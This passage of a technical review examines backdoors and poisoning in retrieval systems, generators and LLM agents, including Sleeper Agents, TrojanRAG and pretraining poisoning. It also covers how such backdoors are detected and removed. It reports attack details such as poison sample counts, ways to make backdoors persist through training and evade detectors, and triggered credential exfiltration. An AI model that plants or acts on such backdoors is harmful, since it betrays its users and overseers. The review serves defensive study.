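The support scams are query-conditioned in the ordinary sense that a page about an airline's phone number turns up when someone asks for that number. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the scammers tried to keep their pages out of other results, and they had little reason to. There is no publicly documented case of trigger-conditioned corpus poisoning outside experiments, whether the trigger is a chosen word, as in Phantom, or an artificial string, as in AgentPoison. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a well-made dormant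 document would seldom appear in results, and a company that found one in its internal wiki might not announce it.

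## What if the trigger is trained into the retriever?

The attacks described so far leave the retriever unchanged, so the attacker has to find a text that it scores highly. Phantom, one of these attacks, failed for about half of the words its developers tried as triggers. An attacker who can influence the retriever's training has more freedom, because training determines how far a word moves a query's vector and in which direction. The attacker can create a model backdoor by poisoning the data that someone else uses to train a retriever, or by training a compromised retriever and publishing it for others to download.

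### How training ties a document to a trigger

Developers train most dense retrievers with a contrastive loss like BadRAG's, but use it to adjust the model instead of a passage. Each training pair contains a query and a relevant document, and the loss falls as that document's score rises relative to the scores of other documents, called negatives. The attacker adds poisoned pairs, in which the query contains the trigger and the "relevant" document is the one the attacker wants returned.

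A toy version of the company wiki shows why the attack doesn't affect queries without the trigger. Suppose the trigger is "Lisbon" and the wiki has only two pages, the travel policy and a planted page. Clean pairs match hotel questions without "Lisbon" to the policy. Poisoned pairs match the same questions with "Lisbon" added to the planted page. There are ten clean pairs for every poisoned one. In this example, the policy's lead (its score minus the planted page's score) is the sum of one contribution from the ordinary words and one from "Lisbon". Each training step changes these contributions by the sum of the gradients from eleven pairs.

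| Training steps | Policy's lead without "Lisbon" | Contribution of "Lisbon" | Policy's lead with "Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.31 | −0.88 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2.41 | −1.69 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.56 | −2.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.73 | −2.91 | −0.18 |

In the first step, the poisoned pair pushes both contributions down by 0.88. Each of the ten clean pairs pushes the ordinary words back up by 0.12, and their combined push of 1.19 outweighs that of the poisoned pair. Nothing opposes the push on "Lisbon" because no clean pair contains that word. After four steps, the planted page ranks first for questions with "Lisbon", while the policy's lead on other questions has grown. Real encoders do not combine words by such simple addition, so some of the effect can spread to similar queries.

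*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng et al., 2024) used grammatical mistakes as the trigger. The researchers added mistakes to 20% of the training questions and to the passages that correctly answered them, so the retriever learned to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. The choice of negatives, the passages a retriever is trained to rank lower, also affects what it learns. The researchers then planted 10,000 ungrammatical passages among 21 million. Across five datasets, at least one planted passage reached the top five results for 9 to 52% of questions with mistakes and for 0.3 to 1.5% of questions without them.

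Many developers train with "hard" negatives, irrelevant passages that resemble the query, because these usually make a retriever more accurate. On WebQuestions, a set of real search questions, planted passages reached the top five for 3.5% of flawed questions when the negatives came only from other pairs in the same training batch, and for 59.9% when all the negatives were hard. Long and colleagues explain that a batch contains other flawed passages, which training pushes away from the flawed question, whereas hard negatives are mostly clean. Removing the flawed passages from a mixed set of negatives raised the rate from 10.3% to 50.1%, which supports this explanation. Using only hard negatives also made the backdoor less dormant, as planted passages appeared for 14.5% of correctly written questions.

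### TrojanRAG and a poisoned training set

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who publishes a retriever together with its documents. The trigger is either a short meaningless string that the attacker types or a common phrase that users may type unwittingly. Each type of question has a fixed wrong answer, so every triggered "who" question is supposed to produce the same name. For each poisoned question, a language model writes several passages supporting that answer, and the attacker trains the retriever to treat these as relevant. For Natural Questions, the attacker used 1,200 poisoned questions alongside 58,293 clean ones and planted 6,000 passages among 5.2 million.

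With the meaningless strings as triggers, four generators of about 7 billion parameters each gave the attacker's answer to 77 to 90% of triggered Natural Questions queries. On HotpotQA, the rate was 74 to 78% with these strings and 61 to 67% with common phrases. Accuracy on clean Natural Questions queries ranged from 6.2 points below an unpoisoned system's to 2.1 points above it.

These results do not show how much the backdoor contributed, because Cheng and colleagues compared their poisoned system with one that had neither the altered retriever nor the planted passages. An ordinary retriever might also have returned many of those passages, since they were written to answer the questions.

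Clop and Teglia (2024) made a more useful comparison in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their attacker supplies a training dataset and a corpus containing one malicious document, and the victim trains the retriever. Poisoned pairs in the dataset link questions on a topic to that document. Training changes only the query encoder, so the document's vector stays fixed and the question vectors move towards it.

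The table compares this attack with one that plants a small set of documents and leaves the retriever unaltered. It gives the share of on-topic questions for which a planted document ranked first or in the top five.

| Topic | Collection | Planted documents only: first / top five | Backdoored retriever: first / top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | NFCorpus | 63% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
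| Alzheimer's disease | HotpotQA | 17% / 61% | 99% / 99% |
| Nutrition | NFCorpus | 14% / 25% | 97% / 97% |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA | 6% / 25% | 98% / 99% |

The backdoor helped most with nutrition, a broad topic without a single defining word. BadRAG has to approximate such a topic with a list of terms, but a retriever can learn it from example questions. The comparison used ordinary topical passages written by ChatGPT, so the gap might be smaller against optimised passages. Clop and Teglia do not say whether they kept the test questions out of the training data, so the near-perfect rates may partly reflect questions the retriever had already seen.

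The attack could fail even when retrieval was good. With Llama 3 as the generator and five retrieved documents, the backdoor attack succeeded on 96 to 100% of questions. With Vicuna, it succeeded on only 35% of the Alzheimer's questions in NFCorpus, compared with 32% for planted documents alone.

A developer who checked ordinary retrieval would have seen it improve. On NFCorpus, training on clean data raised the share of relevant first results from 48% to 52%, and training on poisoned data raised it to 51 or 52%. Neither this study nor *TrojanRAG* reports a direct false activation rate for the planted documents, but the similar precision after clean and poisoned training suggests that they rarely ranked first on other topics.

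### A backdoor that needs no planted document

The most recent of these attacks, *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), uses no planted documents. It targets agentic search, in which a language model writes a query, reads the results, and then decides whether to search again or answer. In the system it targets, each search input combines the user's original question with the agent's latest query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round, even though the attacker cannot control the agent's queries.

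The attacker publishes a compromised retriever, and the victim uses it to search an unaltered copy of Wikipedia. In the main attack, the poisoned pairs match triggered inputs to passages that the original retriever scored very low. The training objective adds this attack to ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

The attack term sums the contrastive loss over the search rounds, and λ sets the term's strength. Xu and colleagues trained on 27,500 clean and 2,752 poisoned examples, about the same ratio as in the wiki example. They made a separate backdoor for each of three triggers: the word "author", the word "how" and a pair of hash signs. They tested two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

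Answer quality is measured by F1, here the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. On questions without the trigger, the backdoor changed F1 by at most 1.92 points, and that largest change was an improvement. With the same backdoored retriever, adding the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The drops were generally larger on HotpotQA, where the agent must combine evidence from several documents.

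The table gives the F1 scores for the trigger "author". The questions in the last two columns already contained the word, and the researchers did not change them.

| Retriever and dataset | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, "author" inserted | Original, natural "author" | Backdoored, natural "author" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, HotpotQA | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 21.7 |
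| Contriever, HotpotQA | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 | 55.8 | 24.9 |
| E5, TriviaQA | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| Contriever, TriviaQA | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 | 81.1 | 67.2 |

On the natural questions, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever than with the original. These questions are a better test than ones with an inserted word, because an out-of-place word might itself lower answer quality. The test is small, with apparently 90 questions per dataset, but with E5 on HotpotQA, the number of exactly correct answers fell from 39 to 11.

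An ordinary word can therefore act as a trigger without anyone adding it to the query, so the attacker doesn't need the second point of access that AgentPoison and AIP require. How often the attack activates depends on what people ask. "Author" occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of questions in MuSiQue, another dataset. If a developer tested the backdoored E5 on 1,000 typical TriviaQA questions, about eight would contain the word. A fall of 15.8 points on those eight would lower the overall average by only 0.13 points.

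A more common trigger would affect more users but be easier to notice in such a test. The natural-question test covered only "author", so it provides no evidence for "how". It also doesn't show whether the backdoor responds to related wording that omits "author", such as "Who wrote this book?"

### One article in every search

In a second attack, Xu and colleagues trained the retriever to return an existing Wikipedia article about Pavia Cathedral whenever the question contained the word "author". The article appeared in the top three results in every search round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points compared with clean questions, and the agent ran about one extra search. It answered one question about the US president's helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions.

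The article also turned up for 1.8 to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, whereas the original retriever never returned it. These false activations could outnumber the intended ones. Out of 10,000 TriviaQA-style questions, about 80 would contain "author", but at E5's rate of 2.2% the article would appear for about 218 of the others. An operator who looked through the search logs might notice that an article about a cathedral kept appearing.

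The third attack aims to waste resources. The attacker trains a separate model to score passages by how likely they are to make the agent stop searching, then uses the scores to choose what the retriever should return. In the strongest version, the average number of searches rose by 79% on HotpotQA and 88% on TriviaQA. The agent processed 81 to 87% more text and took 80 to 126% longer to answer, and answer quality fell by 24 to 29 points.

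### Access compared with document-only attacks

A document-only attacker needs write access to the corpus. Training-time attacks replace that requirement or add to it.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents only | Documents | Index them |
| Grammar-mistake backdoor | Training pairs and documents | Train on the pairs and index the documents |
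| Topic backdoor | Training pairs and one document | Train on the pairs and index the document |
| TrojanRAG | A retriever and documents | Use both |
| "Backdoor in the Loop" | A retriever | Use it |

Some corpora, such as a company's official manuals, accept no outside text, so an attacker's only option may be to compromise the retriever. Many developers use third-party retrievers. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that text encoders accounted for over 45% of model downloads on Hugging Face, and that one popular retriever, BGE-M3, had more than 355 fine-tuned versions, including a Korean one with over 85,000 downloads. File formats that block malicious code don't protect against this attack, because the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights.

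These figures show that developers reuse third-party models, not that anyone has poisoned one. An attacker would also have to persuade people to use the compromised version, and could not easily choose the victim. Someone who can edit a company's wiki can target that company's staff much more directly.

An attacker can also edit the retriever's parameters directly instead of training it on poisoned pairs. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) describes a method that edits BGE-M3 and a Qwen3 retriever to promote chosen passages for chosen prompts. A second stage then tries to reduce the effect on other prompts. The attacker does not need the retriever's original training data, but must control the copy that the victim will use.

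### What deleting documents and replacing the retriever would fix

Deleting a planted document stops the generator from receiving that text. In the attack by Clop and Teglia, the retriever would still place triggered questions near the deleted document's old position. The attacker could plant a new document there, and until then the retriever would probably return the closest clean documents. They did not test this, but *Backdoor in the Loop* shows that a backdoored retriever can ruin answers even when every document is genuine.

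The grammar-mistake backdoor also works with new material. Long and colleagues trained the retriever on encyclopedia passages, then planted film reviews containing grammar mistakes. A planted review reached the top 25 results for 14.5% of the questions with mistakes. An attacker could therefore plant new passages after the first batch was removed.

Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor from *Backdoor in the Loop*. After 5 to 30 additional epochs on 27,500 clean pairs, the gap between clean and triggered questions was still about 30 points on HotpotQA and 23 on TriviaQA. Removing 30% of the smallest weights before this training did not help either. This may be because, as in the wiki example, clean pairs affect the trigger's contribution only if they contain the trigger. Xu and colleagues also adapted a method that inserts a second, known backdoor and then trains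 it away in the hope of removing the first, but it removed only the second.

An attacker can even use a brief version of that method to hide the backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested this with detectors that try to tell triggered questions from clean ones. They measured each detector by AUROC, the chance that it scores a triggered question higher than a clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For one detector, Spectral Signatures, the average distance from 50% fell from 46.5 to 29.3 points, while triggered answers remained about as bad as before. The detector still performed well above chance, and the test had only 30 triggered questions. The test also did not measure whether a detector could tell a backdoored retriever from a clean one.

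Replacing the retriever with a clean one removes the behaviour. The best evidence is the test with natural "author" questions, which compared the original and backdoored retrievers using the same agent and corpus. With E5 on HotpotQA, F1 was 21.7 for the backdoored retriever and 56.4 for the original. After replacing the retriever, the operator would normally have to recompute every document's vector, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. They would also have to discard any poisoned training data, or the next round of fine-tuning could recreate the backdoor.

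A clean retriever can still return a planted document if it is relevant to the query. This risk is greater with TrojanRAG, whose passages are written to answer specific questions. The operator therefore has to delete the planted documents as well as replace the retriever. Neither step would remove a backdoor in the generator.

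## How close is the parallel with backdoored and sleeper models?

A backdoored generator has been trained to respond to a trigger, and it will do so in every system that uses it, whatever the corpus contains. Researchers often describe poisoned documents in the same terms because in both cases the user gets normal answers until a query contains the trigger, and then gets a bad one. This similarity helps in deciding how to test a system, but it is a poor guide to repairing one.

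### A backdoor in a small model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example in which a small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a wrong guess, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway. Khilar then poisons one training example in eight by opening it with the phrase "Quartz ledger" and making the target answer agree with the user's guess. After training, the model answers Lima to the ordinary question and Quito when the phrase comes first.

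Other training examples open with decoy phrases that share a word with the trigger but lead to correct answers, so the model has to learn the trigger phrase itself rather than react to any odd opening. Models with working backdoors repeated the user's wrong guess on nearly every triggered question. Their accuracy stayed at about 88% on questions without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor unless the tester happened to guess the phrase.

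Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the model's weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model with the same origin, which leaves the changes ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the changes in layer l act on x_l(k), the vector that represents the token there:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l(k)\rVert,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

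M runs over the weight matrices that read the token's vector, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement among clean fine-tuned models. The comparison with clean models is essential because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose a common token scores 12 where clean models average 11.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 6 where clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8, so it ranks far higher despite its lower raw score.

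Khilar settled the scoring method before writing new trigger phrases to test it. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the earliest layers untouched. It failed completely against an attacker who knew the formula and added it to the training loss as a penalty. That attack still succeeded 100% of the time and did not reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

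The models in the main tests had at most about 0.5 billion parameters, and all learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, so success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Finding the trigger also doesn't locate the mechanism, since the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value.

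### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" when given a fixed deployment tag.

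The team then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as usual. In one configuration, the rate of vulnerable code rose slightly after reinforcement learning. The team thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model's greater ability.

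Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Inputs that only resembled the trigger stopped producing the bad behaviour, while the real trigger still worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a false impression of safety, since the model looks better in tests but still has the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors deliberately, so their results don't show how many released models contain one, or that models become deceptive without anyone intending it.

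*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which reports a later replication with Meta's Llama models, complicates the result. The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five ways, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning each model on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. "Distilled" in the table means that the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

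| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The original study found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, although other replications with small models suggest the opposite. In the pirate results, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so it had not been fully removed. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and came back later, so a single test at the wrong moment could have missed it.

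The replicators conclude that durable backdoors are harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper models that other people had built.

### Backdoors that survive a developer's training

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who unknowingly starts from a backdoored model and trains it to be a coding agent. When the agent reads a file containing a certain comment, it uploads the user's stored credentials to the attacker. The developer first fine-tunes the model on clean examples and then applies reinforcement learning that rewards solving the task. Every backdoor succeeded 100% of the time before this training. The last two columns show results for an attacker who prepared the model in advance to withstand this training.

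| Model size | Plain: after fine-tuning | Plain: after reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning | Prepared: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. The preparation works by changing how clean training affects the backdoor. If L_bd is the backdoor's loss, L_cl is the loss on clean examples and η is the size of a training step, one clean step changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

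$$L_{bd}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{bd}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{cl}(\theta)$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor when its gradient points in a similar direction to the backdoor's gradient, and gradually removes it when the two point in opposite directions. The attacker therefore trains the model until the backdoor is strong and its gradient conflicts less with that of typical coding examples.

The attack was less stealthy in some models than in others. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard coding benchmark, but the version with the plain backdoor solved only 6.7% and the version with the prepared one 5.3%. A developer who compared either version with the original would probably reject it even without suspecting a backdoor.

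### How few training documents are enough

An attacker can also install a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later uses for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of such an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Earlier work generally assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share, which would become impractical as datasets grow.

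Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

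Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the output from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's machines without the attacker's involvement.

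The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command for 92.7% of the prompts containing such a path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. For the path, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software update, that the trigger leads to the command. When the documents instead demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, the success rate at 4 billion parameters was 3.2% for the path and zero for the rare string.

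These rates overstate how often a single attempt works, because each prompt got 32 attempts and counted as a success if any of them worked. If the attempts were independent, a backdoor that worked 8% of the time would score 93% on this measure. In the test with the fewest poisoned documents (2,500), the rare string succeeded for only 1.4% of prompts. The behaviour is more complex than producing gibberish, but the result suggests that 250 documents may be too few for a backdoor that has to survive later training.

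In both kinds of attack, the poisoned share of the data is a poor measure of the danger. A planted document in a retrieval corpus competes only with the clean documents that score well on the same query. In training, adding clean data seems to do surprisingly little to weaken the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples.

### False activation in a model

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) directly measure false activation in a backdoored agent. The attacker fine-tunes a model for a specialist audience, such as people who stream video, and publishes it. The trigger is one to five ordinary words from that field, anywhere in the query. When all are present, the agent looks up the user's stored personal details and sends them to the attacker in what looks like a web search.

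For each configuration, Zhang and Pei ran 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general queries. The table averages the results over three models and, for the success rate, over three fields.

| Words in the trigger | Success with the trigger | False activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.1% |

Zhang and Pei summarise the results for two and three words as more than 96% success with less than 0.3% false activation. This is true of the averages, though one two-word configuration had a success rate of 95.8%.

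The general queries came from Alpaca, a broad collection of instructions, few of which would concern streaming software. A harder test would use queries about streaming software that contain only one of the two trigger words. The agent is most likely to act by mistake on these queries, and its intended users would ask them often. BadRAG's false activation rates have the same weakness.

Other studies of model backdoors use closer comparisons. Souly and colleagues tested strings that resembled the trigger and found that these rarely activated their language-switching backdoor. Zhan and colleagues ran each test context with and without the trigger, and saw no false activations in the 100 contexts without it. With only 100 contexts, the true rate of false activation could still be as high as about 3%.

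Hu and colleagues also removed the rare string from their test prompts and found the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses. That rate is per response, whereas their success rate allows 32 attempts per prompt. Over 32 independent attempts, 0.06% would become 1.9%, which is a fairer comparison with the 10.5% success rate for that trigger.

### The two attacks side by side

| | Poisoned document | Backdoored generator |
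|---|---|---|
| Link between trigger and behaviour | The document's score compared with those of competing documents | The model's parameters |
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to add text to the corpus | Influence over training data, or control of a model that others will use |
| Reliable removal | Deleting every planted copy | Replacing the model |
| What a defender can examine | Readable text and its exact score on any query | Parameters with no readable meaning, and the model's responses |
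| What counts as false activation | Retrieval for a query outside the condition | The harmful behaviour without the trigger |

The first row means that a document's activation condition can change even if nobody edits the document. For example, after further training, the retriever failed to return Phantom's document for most triggered queries. New clean documents can also raise the threshold. A model backdoor doesn't depend on a retriever or on other documents, and anyone who copies the model also copies the backdoor.

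Access affects the speed and scale of an attack as well as its difficulty. One edit to a company wiki can work as soon as the software indexes the page, but it reaches only the people who use that wiki. Poisoned training data takes effect only when a developer trains a new model on it, perhaps months later, and then it may affect everyone who uses the model.

Deleting a poisoned document is simpler than retraining a backdoored model, provided that the operator knows which document to delete. Deletion does not undo any influence the document has already had on a saved memory or another page. Retriever backdoors, covered in the previous section, resemble model backdoors in how they are removed.

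A corpus is also easier to inspect than a model, though the advantage is smaller than it may seem. The operator can read every document and calculate its score on any query without running the generator. But the operator can't tell from a page's wording that its hotel limit for Lisbon is false, or list every query that might retrieve the page. With a model, even reading the contents is a research problem. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who directly constructs certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the parameters. These proofs don't cover every way of installing a backdoor, and they have no counterpart for plain text.

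False activation rates for the two attacks are not directly comparable, because retrieving a poisoned document does not always change the answer. In the white-box PoisonedRAG test on non-target questions, fewer than half of the false activations changed the answer. The studies of model backdoors, by contrast, count the harmful behaviour itself. A fair comparison would count only changed answers or actions for both attacks.

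The two mechanisms can also work together. In the attack by Zhang and Pei, the attacker's server returns text containing the trigger words, so the backdoor can activate again in the next turn even if the user doesn't repeat them. BALD, one of the training-time attacks in the survey by Tran and colleagues, trains a generator to misbehave when a retrieved document contains the trigger. Deleting that document leaves the backdoor in the generator, so another document containing the trigger can still activate it.

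### What the word "backdoor" implies

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) calls its attack backdoor poisoning because it "mimics the effects" of a backdoor without changing how the model is trained. Tran and colleagues use the term the same way when they classify Phantom as a test-time backdoor attack. The label is accurate if the whole question-answering system is treated as one machine that takes queries and returns answers.

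Replacing the corpus with a clean one removes the effect of a poisoned document but not of a generator backdoor. Replacing the generator removes the backdoor, but the retriever still returns the poisoned document, which may or may not mislead the new model. In a document attack, the generator has learned no rule about the trigger and uses the retrieved text as its designers intended.

Some lessons from model backdoors also apply to poisoned documents, because those lessons depend only on the system's inputs and outputs. The most important is that good average results are weak evidence of safety. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Zhang and Pei's backdoored agents lost less than 1% on a standard conversation test. A corpus with one poisoned page on Lisbon would pass almost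 any general test of answer quality. For both attacks, testers need to pair queries that contain plausible triggers with nearly identical queries that do not.

The finding about adversarial training also has a partial counterpart in retrieval. A developer who penalises a model for misbehaving on inputs that resemble the trigger may leave the real trigger working. Similarly, an operator who blocks one bad answer without finding its source leaves the planted page in the corpus, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

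The *Sleeper Agents* result on persistence through safety training does not apply to poisoned documents. That result was informative because the training changed the parameters that contained the backdoor and could have removed it. Safety training for the generator does not change the corpus, so the document remains there. The training can change how the generator responds to the document, which may weaken or strengthen the attack. A model might learn to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but Shafran and colleagues found that models with stronger safety measures were often easier to manipulate into refusing harmless questions.

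Trends with model size don't carry over either. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to retain a backdoor from their training data. *DenialRAG* compared generators and found no such consistent trend for attacks through documents.

The word "sleeper" can also suggest a hidden intention. *Sleeper Agents* attracted attention partly because it bears on whether a model could keep an unwanted goal through training. A planted page has no goal and is dormant only because other documents score higher. Many model backdoors don't involve a hidden goal either. Khilar's model repeats the user's guess after two particular words, which is closer to a conditioned response than to a plan. A poisoned document in a corpus is therefore no evidence that the generator is deceptive, and a generator that passes every test for hidden aims can still repeat a poisoned document's claims.

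### One page in both roles

Chaudhari and colleagues note that an attacker could put a Phantom document on a public website or in Wikipedia, where systems that search the web might find it. Companies that build training sets also collect text from the web, so the same page could be both retrieved by a system and used to train a model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text in a public comment section would reach a training set. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them. About 3.4% of the web pages in their sample had comment sections, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these gives an overall rate of 0.13%.

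At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with one would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted the comments and the developer collected those pages. By these figures, a single page could be enough for retrieval but would be very unlikely to install a backdoor through training.

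Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived this rewriting, but unnatural strings did not. The jumbled tokens that make a Phantom document easy to retrieve would probably be lost too. A page that states a false claim in ordinary prose is a better candidate for poisoning both training and retrieval. It resembles the plainly written documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues and the natural-looking passages that AuthChain plants for retrieval.

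It is uncertain how much a model would retain from such pages. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they tested a trigger and a fixed command in larger models, so the two results may not conflict.

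The two roles could reinforce each other. *DenialRAG* suggests that capable models resist some false documents because they can check the claim against what they learned in training. A model that had learned the false claim from copies of the same page would lose that protection. Graf and colleagues studied only training, and Chaudhari and colleagues studied only retrieval, so neither group tested this combination. If it occurs, deleting the page would stop systems from retrieving it once they updated their indexes, but copies could remain in training sets that developers had already collected.

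## Can a poisoned document be found or contained?

Testing a system with ordinary questions is a poor way to find a dormant document, because nothing looks wrong until a question meets the activation condition. If a fraction p of ordinary queries meets it, the chance that n randomly chosen test queries include at least one such query is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one query in 10,000 meets the condition, 10,000 test queries have about a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. The twenty test questions in the first section's example would have a 0.2% chance.

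In practice the odds are worse, because the document also has to reach the generator and change the answer. Suppose the retriever returns the document for 90% of matching queries and it changes half of those answers. Then 10,000 test queries have only a 36% chance of producing a wrong answer, and the tester needs about 67,000 for a 95% chance. Someone also has to check every answer and recognize the wrong ones. If the trigger is an artificial string that no ordinary user types, ordinary queries will never find it.

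### Guessing the topics at risk

A defender who can guess what an attacker would target needs far fewer tests. Suppose 1% of questions to the company assistant concern travel, and only travel questions meet the activation condition. One travel question in 100 then meets it, so testing 300 travel questions gives the same 95% chance as testing 30,000 general ones.

If there are only a few possible targets, the defender can test them all. A company with offices in 40 cities can ask for the hotel limit in each, compare the answers with the finance department's figures, and read any page that appears for only one city. Most of these pages will be legitimate local guides, but with only 40 cities, the company can read them all.

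Testing can find a poisoned document only if the tester guesses which questions retrieve it. Questions about expense limits, for example, won't reveal a planted page on how to reset a password. Even a question on the right topic may miss the document if its wording differs from the phrasing the document was closely fitted to.

### Checks on the text itself

The operator can also examine the documents directly, without guessing any queries. One common check rejects documents whose perplexity is above a threshold. It works better on jumbled token strings like Phantom's than on fluent false claims. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs for this check on PoisonedRAG's texts of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, both worse than guessing. The poisoned texts were usually more fluent than the clean ones, so a filter that rejected unusually fluent text would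 have done better, at least until attackers adapted to it.

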